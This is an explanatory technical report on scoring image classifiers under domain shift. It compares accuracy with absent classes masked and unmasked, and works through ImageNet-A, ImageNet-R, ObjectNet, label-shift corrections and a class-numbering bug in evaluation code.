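# Open-set accuracy under domain shift: scoring a classifier on all its classes or only on those present

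## What masked and unmasked accuracy measure

An image classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list, and its accuracy is the share of pictures it labels correctly. Accuracy therefore depends on the list as well as the pictures. Testers can usually ignore the list because the test pictures cover the same classes as the training pictures, but it matters when new test data contain only some of those classes.

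Suppose a classifier has learned 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. To test how well it handles drawings, a tester picks ImageNet-R, a set of cartoons, paintings and other renditions that Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected for 200 of those classes. The set includes lighthouses but no radiators, yet the classifier still computes scores for "radiator" and the 799 other absent classes. The tester has to decide whether those 800 labels remain possible answers. Each choice gives its own accuracy for the same model on the same images, and a reader cannot tell from a single percentage which choice was made.

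### Logits, softmax and the mask

For every image the classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a textbook chapter, works through an example with three classes, in which the logits are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The softmax function turns such scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all candidates:

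$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

where $o_j$ is the logit of class j. The example comes out at 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. A higher logit always gives a higher probability, so softmax keeps the order of the classes, and a tester who only needs the predicted label can skip it and take the class with the highest logit.

Masking means removing chosen classes from the candidates before that last step. Without "chicken" on the list, the classifier answers "cat". The logits of cat and dog are still 1.0 and 0.3, and cat is still about twice as probable as dog, because the ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. But the sum in the denominator shrinks, which raises cat's probability from 0.21 to 0.67. Masking doesn't change the model, so it requires no retraining, and one run over the test images gives both the masked and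 the unmasked answers.

Suppose a classifier labels a picture "chicken", and masking that class changes the label to "cat". The mask corrects the answer if the picture shows a cat, but if it shows a dog, the answer is wrong either way. If the picture shows a chicken, the mask removes the correct answer, so a tester should mask only classes that do not occur in the test data.

### Acc(A/B) and the masking gap

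Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, use a notation that puts the list of candidates in plain view. Acc(A/B) is the accuracy on images whose true class is in set A when the classifier chooses among the classes in set B:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(A/B) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i \in A]\;\mathbf{1}[\,y_i = \arg\max_{c \in B} o_c(x_i)\,]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i \in A]}$$

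Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its true class and $o_c(x_i)$ the logit of class c for that image. The symbol **1**[...] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not. The denominator counts the images whose true class is in A, and the numerator counts how many of these images have their true class as the highest logit among the classes in B. Every image has equal weight, so classes with more test images have more influence on the result.

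Two sets are needed to apply this. Y is the full label space, that is, all the classes the classifier can answer with. A is the set of classes that occur in the target data, the data from the new domain. Masked accuracy is then Acc(A/A) and unmasked accuracy is Acc(A/Y). In the opening case A has 200 members and Y has 1,000. The masking gap is the difference on the same images:

masking gap = Acc(A/A) − Acc(A/Y)

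Masked accuracy cannot be lower than unmasked accuracy. Dive into Deep Learning defines the margin of an example as the logit of the true class minus the highest competing logit, and the classifier is right when the margin is above zero. Masking classes that do not occur in the data only removes competitors, so the margin grows or stays the same. If the classifier gets an image right with 1,000 candidate classes, it also gets it right with 200. The gap between the two accuracies therefore consists of images on which the true class beats every other class present in the data but loses to at least one absent class.

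The gap between masked and unmasked accuracy counts the images that the mask corrects, which are only some of the images on which the classifier names an absent class. As an invented example, suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes is tested on 100 drawings, all from 200 of those classes. It labels 50 correctly, gives 20 a wrong label from among the 200, and gives 30 a label from among the other 800. Unmasked accuracy is 50%. The mask limits the classifier to the 200 classes, so the first 50 stay right, the next 20 stay wrong, and each of the last 30 gets the highest-scoring class among the 200. If that class is correct for 12 of them, masked accuracy is 62%. The gap is 12 percentage points, even though 30% of the original answers could not have been correct.

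The mask also makes the task easier whatever the model, because it leaves fewer classes to choose from. Random guessing is right on 0.5% of images with 200 equally likely candidates and on 0.1% with 1,000. Masked accuracy measures how well a classifier separates the classes present when its predictions are restricted to them, and unmasked accuracy measures how well it does without that restriction.

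### Domain shift and label shift

ImageNet-R differs from the source data, the photographs on which the classifier learned, in two respects at once. The standard way to pull them apart is to write the probability of meeting image x with class y as a product:

p(x, y) = p(y) · p(x|y)

The first factor is how often each class occurs. The second is what images of a class look like.

Domain shift here means a change in the second factor. A lighthouse in a cartoon, for example, has different textures and outlines from one in a photograph. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, calls the pure case conditional shift, in which the distribution of features within each class changes while the class proportions stay fixed. The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* lecture notes, by contrast, give clipart, real photos and paintings as examples of different domains and add that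 the entire distribution typically changes between them. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives a similar example, training on photos of cats and dogs and testing on cartoons of them, but classes it as covariate shift. That term splits the probability the other way, into the distribution of images, which changes, and the probability of a label given an image, which does not. Conditional shift and covariate shift can both describe the same data, since a cartoon cat looks different from a photographed one but is still a cat.

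Label shift is a change in the first factor alone. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate it with a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays and was trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. An outbreak in January makes pneumonia far more common, but an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia looks the same as before.

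An absent class is the extreme case of label shift, in which the class's frequency in the target data falls to zero. The method of Lipton and colleagues allows this because it requires every class in the target data to occur in the source data, but not the reverse.

Masking is a crude form of a known correction. A classifier's probabilities reflect the class frequencies of its training data, as *Disentangling Label Distribution for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2020) shows with Bayes' rule. The probability of a class given an image is proportional to p(y) · p(x|y), and p(y) comes from the source. If only the frequencies have changed, the correction is to multiply each class's probability by its target frequency divided by its source frequency, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) includes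 this step in its algorithm. The multiplier for an absent class is zero. A mask also multiplies absent classes by zero, but it multiplies all the others by the same number, regardless of how their frequencies have changed.

So masking amounts to the full correction if the remaining classes keep their frequencies relative to one another and images of each class look as they did in training. Drawings break the second condition by design, and it may rarely hold outside benchmarks either. *RLSbench* (2023), a study of relaxed label shift, names healthcare and self-driving as fields where class frequencies and class appearance can both be expected to change across places and over time. Under domain shift, a mask still rules out answers that are certainly wrong, but it does not correct the scores of the remaining classes.

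### Absent, unknown and held-out classes

An absent class is one that is in the label space but has no examples in the target data. For example, when a classifier with ImageNet's 1,000 labels is tested on ImageNet-R, "radiator" is an absent class.

An unknown class, conversely, occurs in the target data but is missing from the label space. Garg and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises diseases from their clinical signs when COVID-19 arrives. The system has no label for COVID-19, so any answer it gives for a COVID-19 patient is wrong. Masking doesn't help, because it only removes labels and cannot add the missing one.

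Held-out classes come up when a model learns in two stages. Mai and colleagues use Office-Home, a dataset with 65 classes of images in four domains. They train a network on one domain (pre-training), continue its training on 30 randomly selected classes from another domain (fine-tuning), and then test it on all 65 classes in that second domain. The other 35 are held-out classes, which the model learned in pre-training and which appear in the test data but not in the fine-tuning data. They are the correct answers for many of the test images, so masking them because they were missing from the fine-tuning data would make those images impossible to classify correctly.

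The word "absent" can describe nearly opposite situations, depending on which data a class is missing from. Mai and colleagues call their 35 classes "absent" because they are missing from the fine-tuning data. *OVANet*, a paper on adapting a model to a domain whose classes may differ from those of the source, defines "unknown" classes as those absent from the labelled source data but present in the target. From here on, an absent class is always one that is absent from the target data.

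### Two meanings of "open-set accuracy"

The phrase "open-set accuracy" has a similar problem, and here the two meanings lead to different experiments.

In the first meaning, the set of possible answers is open, or at least much larger than the set of classes in the test. Fu and Sigal (2016), in *Semi-supervised Vocabulary-informed Learning*, start from zero-shot learning, in which a model has to recognise classes that had no images in its training data. The usual test let the model choose only among those new classes. Fu and Sigal objected that this rules out confusion between new and familiar classes, which "greatly and unrealistically simplifies the problem". They instead let the model pick a name from a vocabulary of up to 310,000 entries. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vocabulary-informed Zero-shot and Open-set Learning*, later explained that this setting differs from others because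 the candidates include "distractor" classes that exist in neither the source nor the target data.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, define the same kind of quantity for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. They take images from a target vocabulary and add "non-target" names, which match none of the input images, to the candidates. In the notation above, this is Acc(A/Y), where Y is the enlarged list. Absent classes differ in how much chance a model has had to learn what they look like. The ImageNet classifier in the opening case was trained on photographs of radiators, whereas a distractor in the vocabulary of Fu and colleagues is only a word with a position in a space of word meanings.

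In the second meaning, some test images belong to unknown classes, and the model gets credit for not assigning them to a known class. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) formalises this as a task in which the model returns probabilities over the known classes and a score for whether the image belongs to any of them. *An In-Depth Study on Open-Set Camera Model Identification* (2019) addresses the problem of tracing a photo to the camera model that took it. It uses a simple accuracy measure, the average of the accuracy on images from known cameras and the share of images from unknown cameras that the system labels "unknown".

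The two measures are not interchangeable. The second can't be computed on ImageNet-R, which has no images of unknown classes, because the second half of the average would require dividing by zero. A classifier can also reach a high Acc(A/Y) without being able to reject any image. From here on, this report calls the first measure "unmasked accuracy" and the second "accuracy with rejection".

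## How absent classes lower accuracy, and why domain shift can enlarge the loss

An absent class is never the right answer for a target image, so it can lower accuracy only by outscoring the true class. How often this happens depends on which other classes the label space contains and how far the true class's score exceeds theirs. Domain shift can shrink this margin, and the same absent classes then lower accuracy by more.

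### Why masking cannot lower accuracy when the scores stay fixed

Masking absent classes only removes competitors, so masked accuracy cannot fall below unmasked accuracy. In symbols, a classifier without a mask labels an image x of class y correctly if both of these conditions hold:

$$o_y(x) > \max_{c \in A,\; c \neq y} o_c(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad o_y(x) > \max_{c \in Y \setminus A} o_c(x)$$

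With the mask, only the condition on the left remains. The masking gap is the share of images that meet it and fail the one on the right. Leaving ties aside, and with n for the number of target images:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{c \in A,\; c \neq y_i} o_c(x_i) \;<\; o_{y_i}(x_i) \;<\; \max_{c \in Y \setminus A} o_c(x_i)\Big]$$

Suppose a classifier knows four classes and the target data contain only lighthouses and castles. For a drawing of a lighthouse it computes these (invented) logits:

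| Class | Status | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | present, true class | 3.0 |
| castle | present | 2.1 |
| water tower | absent | 3.4 |
| radiator | absent | 0.2 |

Without a mask, the classifier predicts "water tower". With "water tower" and "radiator" masked, it predicts "lighthouse", whose logit of 3.0 is higher than the next highest, 2.1. The true class's logit is higher than that of every other present class but lower than that of at least one absent class, so this image counts towards the gap. If the logit for "castle" had been 3.2, the prediction would have been wrong with or without the mask.

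Since the argument applies to each image separately, it also holds within each class and for any weighting of the classes. It doesn't depend on the domain or sample size. If a results table shows lower masked than unmasked accuracy on the same images, either the table contains a mistake or something besides the list of classes changed.

Removing the absent classes may change the logits of those that remain. A language model with the candidate labels in its prompt can score "lighthouse" differently once "water tower" is gone from the list, so its accuracy can rise or fall. Retraining has a similar effect, because a network trained on only the 200 present classes ends up with different weights from one trained on all 1,000, and it may miss features it would have learned from the other 800. *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2017)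 calls a classifier "marginal" if each class's score depends only on that class and its own training examples, which avoids this problem. Multilayer neural networks are not marginal, because their weights are trained jointly on all the classes. The inequality still holds for a network masked after training, because the mask doesn't change the weights.

### The group of classes and the class within it

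Mai and colleagues split the softmax probability of a class into two factors, the probability of its group of classes and its share within the group. If the groups are the present and the absent classes, the probability of a present class c is:

$$p(c \mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_{k \in A} e^{o_k(x)}}{\sum_{k \in Y} e^{o_k(x)}}}_{\text{group factor}} \times \underbrace{\frac{e^{o_c(x)}}{\sum_{k \in A} e^{o_k(x)}}}_{\text{within-group factor}}$$

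For the drawing above, the classifier assigns 48% of the probability to lighthouse and castle together. Lighthouse gets 71% of that, or 34% overall, compared with 50% for water tower.

Masking sets the group factor to 1 and leaves the within-group factor unchanged. The probability of lighthouse rises from 34% to 71% only because the tester has ruled out every class except lighthouse and castle. Mai and colleagues split the probabilities in the same way for models fine-tuned on only some of their classes, and traced the loss of accuracy to the group factor.

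A classifier can still answer correctly when the group factor is low, because an absent class lowers accuracy only if it scores higher than every other class, however much probability the absent classes hold together. Suppose a clear photograph of a lighthouse gets a logit of 6.0 for lighthouse, the other logits are as in the table, and the label space has 800 absent classes that all score 0.2, like the radiator. Those 800 classes together hold 69% of the probability and the two present classes only 29%, but the classifier still answers "lighthouse" because no other class has a higher logit.

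### How a shrinking lead widens the gap

In the photograph, lighthouse leads water tower by 2.6 and castle by 3.9. In the drawing, the lighthouse logit is 3.0 lower, so it still leads castle by 0.9 but trails water tower by 0.4. The classifier's answer is therefore still correct with masking, but changes to water tower without it. The water tower logit is 3.4 in both pictures, so the error comes from the weaker response to the true class.

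If the lighthouse logit fell further, to 1.8, castle would outscore it too. The masked answer would then also be wrong, and the image would no longer count towards the gap. So the gap can widen under a moderate shift and narrow again under a severe one.

Slavutsky and Benjamini (2020), in *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes*, use a formula that shows how large this effect can be. For each image, $C_x$ is the probability that the true class outscores a wrong class picked at random. With k candidates the true class has k − 1 rivals and must outscore them all. If the rivals are independent random picks, it succeeds with probability $C_x^{k-1}$, and the expected accuracy is the average over images:

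$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy with } k \text{ classes}] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[C_x^{\,k-1}\big]$$

The next table applies the formula to single images, with 200 and with 1,000 candidates:

| $C_x$ | Chance of a correct answer, 200 candidates | Chance of a correct answer, 1,000 candidates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 0.8 points |
| 0.9999 | 98.0% | 90.5% | 7.5 points |
| 0.999 | 81.9% | 36.8% | 45.1 points |
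| 0.99 | 13.5% | 0.0% | 13.5 points |

Between the first row and the third, the chance that a random rival outscores the correct class rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. With 999 rivals, that is enough to make most of the correct answers wrong. The accuracy gap between 200 and 1,000 candidates peaks at about 54 points, when the chance is one in 500. If rivals win more often than that, the classifier makes so many errors with 200 candidates that few correct answers remain for the other 800 to change. The same change of domain can therefore widen the gap for a strong classifier and narrow it for a weak one.

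In general, a tester cannot work out the size of a masking gap under domain shift without labelling some target images. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete knowledge of the source data, together with unlabelled target images, determines a classifier's target accuracy only under assumptions that fix how labels relate to images in the target. It gives an example in which the same images are compatible with one error rate if the shift is a covariate shift and another if it is a label shift. The paper's method estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. With one network, its average error was 0.8 percentage points on natural shifts of ImageNet, but 18 points on a test in which one set of broad object classes contained kinds of object that were missing from training.

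### Number of classes and similarity between them

The formula above also gives the chance levels of 0.5% for 200 classes and 0.1% for 1,000, because a guesser's $C_x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the average of $C_x^{k-1}$ equal to 1/k. The mask therefore raises a guesser's accuracy by 0.4 of a percentage point, far less than the differences in the table. Adjusting for chance does not make the two accuracies comparable. The usual adjustment, which subtracts the chance level and divides by one minus the chance level, only changes a masked accuracy of 70% to 69.8% and an unmasked accuracy of 45% to 44.9%.

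What the longer list costs a real classifier depends on its close rivals. Zheng and colleagues prove a theorem equivalent to the formula of Slavutsky and Benjamini:

$$\text{average accuracy with } k \text{ classes} = 1 - (k-1)\int_0^1 D(u)\,u^{k-2}\,du$$

Here D(u) is the share of images for which $C_x$ is at most u. It describes how well the classifier separates classes and does not depend on k. The number of classes enters only through the weight $(k-1)u^{k-2}$, which for large k is concentrated just below u = 1. With 1,000 classes, it makes little difference whether the true class scores higher than 90% or 95% of the other classes, since the image is misclassified either way. Accuracy depends mainly on the share of images for which almost no other class scores higher than the true one.

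Zheng and colleagues also trained three kinds of classifier to read printed characters of the Telugu script, with 50 training and 50 test examples per character. They compared the accuracy on 100 randomly chosen characters with that on all 400:

| Classifier | 100 classes | 400 classes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep convolutional network | 99.1% | 98.6% | 0.5 points |
| Logistic regression | 84.9% | 71.1% | 13.8 points |
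| Support vector machine | 75.8% | 54.5% | 21.3 points |

These drops are not masking gaps, because the researchers trained a separate classifier for each set of classes, and the larger test also contains images of the 300 added characters. But the number of classes alone cannot explain why adding the same 300 classes lowered accuracy by anywhere from half a point to 21 points across the three classifiers.

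The theorem also assumes that the classes are drawn at random from a larger population. Zheng and colleagues concede that people often choose them at least partly by hand, and that many label sets come from dividing a hierarchy into branches. A mask in a real test may then remove a whole branch. The gap will be larger than the formula predicts if the absent classes include those closest to the present ones, as water towers might be to lighthouses, and smaller if all the absent classes are as remote as radiators. In the four-class example, masking "water tower" corrects the answer, while masking "radiator" changes nothing.

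A tester who has saved all the logits can check which case applies. Zheng and colleagues show how to count the random subsets of classes on which a marginal classifier would get an image right, using only the rank of the true class. The same count works for a trained network under a mask. If exactly one of 999 wrong classes outscores the true class, a random mask that keeps the true class and 199 others removes that rival 80% of the time. If ten wrong classes outscore it, the mask removes all ten only 11% of the time. Averaging these chances over the target images gives the expected accuracy under a random mask of the same size. If the actual mask yields a higher accuracy, the absent classes are closer rivals than randomly chosen ones.

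### Splitting a drop in accuracy into two parts

Suppose a classifier has the following invented accuracies. The source and target images come from the same classes, so the first row is a matched-subset baseline.

| | Masked | Unmasked | Masking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source images | 95% | 92% | 3 points |
| Target images | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Change | −25 points | −47 points | +22 points |

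Unmasked accuracy is masked accuracy minus the gap, so the drop in unmasked accuracy is the drop in masked accuracy plus the growth of the gap:

47 points = 25 points + 22 points

All 47 points come from the shift, because the classifier has the same label space in both rows. Of these, 25 points are lost because the classifier has become worse at telling the present classes apart. The other 22 are the increase in images on which it would pick the right class from among those present but instead picks an absent one. This increase depends on both the shift and the absent classes, since the gap between the two accuracies would have stayed at 3 points without the shift and would not exist without absent classes.

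A gap in percentage points is an imperfect measure because, when masked accuracy falls, there are fewer correct answers that the absent classes can turn into errors. Dividing unmasked by masked accuracy avoids this problem by giving the share of answers correct with the mask that are also correct without it. That share is 97% on the source images (92/95) and 64% on the target images (45/70). Had it stayed at 97%, the gap on the target images would have been about 2 points.

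The split works only if each comparison stays within one column. Comparing the masked source accuracy of 95% with the unmasked target accuracy of 45% gives a drop of 50 points. This overstates the effect of the shift on unmasked accuracy by 3 points, because the source gap was there before any shift. The error is much larger if a reader takes the 50 points as the classifier's loss of ability to tell the present classes apart, which is 25 points. Comparing unmasked source accuracy with masked target accuracy gives a drop of only 22 points, which makes the model look more robust than it is by either measure.

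The source images must also cover the same classes as the target images, because some classes are easier than others. When Garg and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their tests of accuracy prediction, they therefore included a version of ImageNet restricted to the same 200 classes.

### Masking as the limit of a prior correction

Masking never lowers accuracy when the scores stay fixed, but that does not make the masked answer the best one available. To see when it is, start from the correction for changed class frequencies, which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive from Bayes' theorem. Write $p_S$ for probabilities in the source data and $p_T$ for those in the target data. Bayes' theorem gives what images of class y look like in each:

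$$p_S(x \mid y) = \frac{p_S(y \mid x)\,p_S(x)}{p_S(y)} \qquad\qquad p_T(x \mid y) = \frac{p_T(y \mid x)\,p_T(x)}{p_T(y)}$$

If images of each class look the same in both, the two left-hand sides are equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and solving for the target probability of the class gives:

$$p_T(y \mid x) = \frac{p_S(x)}{p_T(x)} \cdot \frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)} \cdot p_S(y \mid x)$$

The ratio $p_S(x)/p_T(x)$ is the same for every class, and the requirement that the probabilities add up to one fixes its value.

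The correction adds the logarithm of $p_T(y)/p_S(y)$ to each class's logit. Halving a class's frequency lowers its logit by 0.7, dividing the frequency by a hundred lowers it by 4.6, and the penalty grows without limit as the frequency approaches zero. At zero, the class cannot be predicted, just as if it were masked. If the present classes also keep their relative frequencies, the corrected probability of each is its within-group factor.

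Some methods penalize absent classes without excluding them. *GRAFT* (2026), a method for adapting vision-language models to the images they are used on, estimates class frequencies from each batch and adds a small constant to every count. In a batch of 64 images with 1,000 candidate classes and a constant of one half, a class with 16 images gets 33 times the weight of a class with none. For a plain softmax classifier, that would lower the absent class's logit by about 3.5 relative to the other class, enough to overturn the water tower's lead of 0.4 but not a lead of 4. The advantage over a hard mask is that a class missing from earlier batches can still be predicted in a later one.

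The correction gives the best possible accuracy if the source probabilities are right, the tester knows the target frequencies, and images of each class look as they did in the source data. Saerens and colleagues tested it on artificial data constructed to meet the last condition. They trained a network on two equally common classes and applied it to test sets with other proportions. When one class made up 10% of the test set, correcting with the true frequencies raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. They also estimated the frequencies from unlabelled test data by repeatedly correcting the predictions and averaging them to get new frequencies. Correcting with the estimated frequencies raised accuracy to 93.6%, although the estimate for the rare class was 14.7% instead of 10%.

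When appearance changes too, the two left-hand sides are no longer equal, and the derivation leaves a further factor:

$$p_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_S(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)} \cdot \frac{p_T(x \mid y)}{p_S(x \mid y)}$$

The last ratio measures how much more or less typical the image is of class y in the new domain than in the old one. It makes no difference for an absent class, because the class's target frequency is zero and predicting it is still always wrong. But the ratio can change the ranking of the present classes. In the four-class example, lighthouse has odds of about 2.5 to 1 over castle after masking. Suppose the ratio for this drawing is three times as high for castle as for lighthouse, perhaps because artists draw castles in a way the classifier could not learn from photographs. The correct odds are then about 0.8 to 1, and castle is the better guess. The mask does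 not account for this ratio, so the prediction remains "lighthouse".

The conditions are hard to guarantee in practice. Neural networks whose confidence matches their accuracy on source data seldom keep that match in a new domain, as Garg and colleagues point out in their work on predicting accuracy, so the source probabilities are already suspect. In their paper on open set label shift, Garg and colleagues note that theories of adaptation mostly require the target images to fall within the range of the source images, and that benchmarks such as Office-Home violate this. The term "extreme label shift" can hide the difficulty, since *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) applies it to targets with absent classes while also letting the source and target images come from different distributions.

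Han, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training*, nevertheless apply the correction to CLIP, estimating class frequencies as images arrive. They do not know how common each class was in CLIP's training data, so they treat all classes as equally common there. They also assume that images of each class look the same in training and in use, because they consider CLIP's training data varied enough to cover most targets. They report consistent gains across 14 datasets. The correction can therefore be useful even when nobody has verified its conditions, though the corrected answers may not be the best possible.

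An estimated correction can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one if the estimate is wrong, because it gives the present classes different weights. A mask that removes only absent classes avoids this risk because it does not change the order of the present classes, so the inequality holds however much the images have changed.

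## Evidence from test sets built on ImageNet's classes

Three widely used test sets contain new pictures of some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each cover 200 of the classes and ObjectNet covers 113, so at least 800 of an ImageNet classifier's classes are absent from each set. The sets should therefore be useful for measuring the masking gap, the difference between accuracy scored on all classes and accuracy scored on only those present, but published tables seldom give both accuracies for the same model. Mismatched class numbers, pooled labels or pictures with several objects can also produce differences that look like a masking gap.

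### How the test sets choose images and classes

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from ordinary photographs that a standard classifier gets wrong. They downloaded pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. They had fine-tuned one version on 200 classes and restricted the other to the same classes by masking the other 800 of its 1,000 logits. They took ten crops of each picture and deleted the picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. For dragonflies, this cut 81,413 pictures to 8,925. Limiting how often the same misclassification could appear left 1,452, from which the team picked 80 by hand. The full set has 7,500 images.

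If a network misclassifies a picture with 200 candidate classes, it also misclassifies it with all 1,000. The ResNet-50 used for the masked filter therefore scores about zero on ImageNet-A under either protocol, so its masking gap is also about zero. A filter with 1,000 candidates would also have kept pictures on which the true class beats the other 199 but loses to classes absent from the test set.

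For networks not used in the filtering, the gap can be larger, but it can't exceed masked accuracy. DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, gets about 2% of ImageNet-A right. If that figure is masked accuracy, including the absent classes can lower it by at most about 2 points. ImageNet-A is therefore of little use for measuring the effect of absent classes on models that get few of its images right.

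Hendrycks and colleagues chose the 200 classes with the aim of making every error among them egregious, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. They saw less point in counting confusions between Norwich and Norfolk terriers, and they avoided groups of classes that tend to overlap, such as "honeycomb", "bee", "bee house" and "bee eater". If one class from such a group is in the test set, the others are absent classes that closely resemble it. A classifier with all 1,000 labels can still make the subtle confusions the designers wanted to exclude, so removing the 800 absent classes may raise accuracy more than removing 800 at random would.

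The paper's baseline is ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, for which it gives the usual accuracy as 90% or more. This is the matched-subset baseline from the previous section if the test-set and baseline scores use the same candidate classes.

ImageNet-R has 30,000 images, and results on it are also reported as a drop in accuracy from ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. Unlike ImageNet-A's, its images were not selected to defeat a particular network, so ordinary classifiers get enough of them right for a sizeable gap to appear.

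ObjectNet consists of photographs of household objects that people took in their own homes, following instructions to vary the background, rotation and viewpoint. It has 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. The other 200 are unknown to an ImageNet classifier, so ObjectNet's creators test such classifiers only on the shared classes and compare the results with ImageNet accuracy on the same classes. After the unknown classes are removed, the classifier still has more than 800 labels that match nothing in the remaining pictures, so evaluators must still decide whether to count those labels as possible answers.

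### What evaluation code allows as an answer

Most researchers rely on shared evaluation software, so its defaults can determine which accuracy they report. One common source of scores is timm, Hugging Face's library of image models. According to *Validation and Benchmark Results*, the guide to timm's results folder, the accuracy drops for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are measured against clean ImageNet images from each test set's own 200 classes. For ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches covering all 1,000 classes, the baseline is the full ImageNet validation set. Hugging Face's *Changelog* lists an October 31, 2025 update to the result files that added models and checked the scores across several software versions.

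The guide specifies the images in each comparison but not the candidate classes, so readers can't tell from it whether a drop is in Acc(A/A) or Acc(A/Y). To compare timm's numbers with another table, they have to check the command that produced them.

CoreNet, Apple's library for training neural networks, keeps the shared code for its shifted versions of ImageNet in *base_imagenet_shift_dataset.py* (2024). This file sets the number of classes to 1,000, converts each test label to its position in ImageNet's list, and checks that the model has at least 1,000 outputs. Nothing in the file removes a logit. If nothing else in the evaluation does either, the model's answer is the class with the highest of all 1,000 logits, and the score is unmasked.

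The setting of 1,000 classes would not prove this by itself, because a tester can mask a class by replacing its logit with minus infinity. Masking 800 classes this way makes them impossible to predict but leaves the list 1,000 entries long. The software uses the setting to number the labels, and any masking is a separate step.

### A false drop from mismatched class numbers

The label conversion in Apple's code prevents a mistake that can look like a very large masking gap. Image-loading software commonly numbers folders in alphabetical order, so a test set with 200 folders gets labels from 0 to 199, while an ImageNet classifier outputs numbers from 0 to 999. If lighthouses are labelled 120 in the test set but 437 in ImageNet, a classifier's correct answer of 437 counts as an error.

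Apple's *Source code for data.datasets.classification.imagenet_r* (2023) avoids this for ImageNet-R by looking up each class's identifier in ImageNet's list, and Apple's *imagenet_a.py* (2024) does the same for ImageNet-A.

Without this step, even a perfect classifier can score zero. If the folders follow ImageNet's order, a folder keeps its ImageNet number only if every earlier ImageNet class is also in the test set. If the first of the 1,000 classes is missing, every folder's number is wrong. A prediction then counts as correct only when the classifier mistakes the image for another class whose number happens to match the folder's, so accuracy falls to around chance or below.

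Masking can hide a mismatch between the folder labels and ImageNet's class numbers. Keeping only the 200 relevant logits, in ImageNet's order, also renumbers them from 0 to 199, so they match the folders. The masked run might then score 36% and the unmasked run 0.1%, with most or all of the gap coming from the numbering rather than from removing the other classes. Some copies of a dataset may also have numbered folders instead of ImageNet's identifiers. Alphabetical sorting puts "10" before "2", so the masked score can be wrong on those copies too.

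ResNet-50 is supposed to fail on ImageNet-A, so a low score there cannot reveal an error in how the labels are numbered. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) adapted a ResNet-50 to ImageNet-A without labels, and its accuracy rose from 0% to 0.13%, which they describe as a return to chance. A numbering bug could have produced the same figures. The better check is to run clean ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes through the same code. If accuracy on those is also close to zero, the labels are at fault, and the score on the shifted images is not evidence about the effect of absent classes.

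### Masked and unmasked scores for the same network

The cleanest pairs come from an experiment with another purpose. Mai and colleagues split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-Sketch at random into two halves, one for fine-tuning and one to hold out. Before any fine-tuning, they tested two ImageNet networks on sketches from the second half, first with all 1,000 classes as candidates and then with only the 500 to which the sketches belong. For these images the other 500 classes are absent, so the difference is a masking gap in the exact sense:

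| Network | 1,000 candidates | 500 candidates | Masking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.4% | 29.6% | 6.2 points |
| ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer) | 21.9% | 27.3% | 5.4 points |

Each row compares the same weights on the same set of about 5,000 images, so sampling error is well under a point. About a fifth of the answers that are right with the mask become wrong without it. Mai and colleagues do not report both accuracies, with and without the mask, for ordinary photographs of these classes, so one cannot tell from their numbers how much of the gap existed before the shift.

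ImageNet-R should show a larger gap because it leaves out 800 classes instead of 500, and two published figures for ResNet-50 suggest that it does. The usual figure is 36.2% accuracy (63.8% error), which Rusak and colleagues take from the work that introduced the dataset. Mai and colleagues report 23.8% accuracy in their appendix. If the first figure was scored on only the classes present and the second on all classes, the gap is 12.4 points, and the network loses about a third of its correct answers when the absent classes are included.

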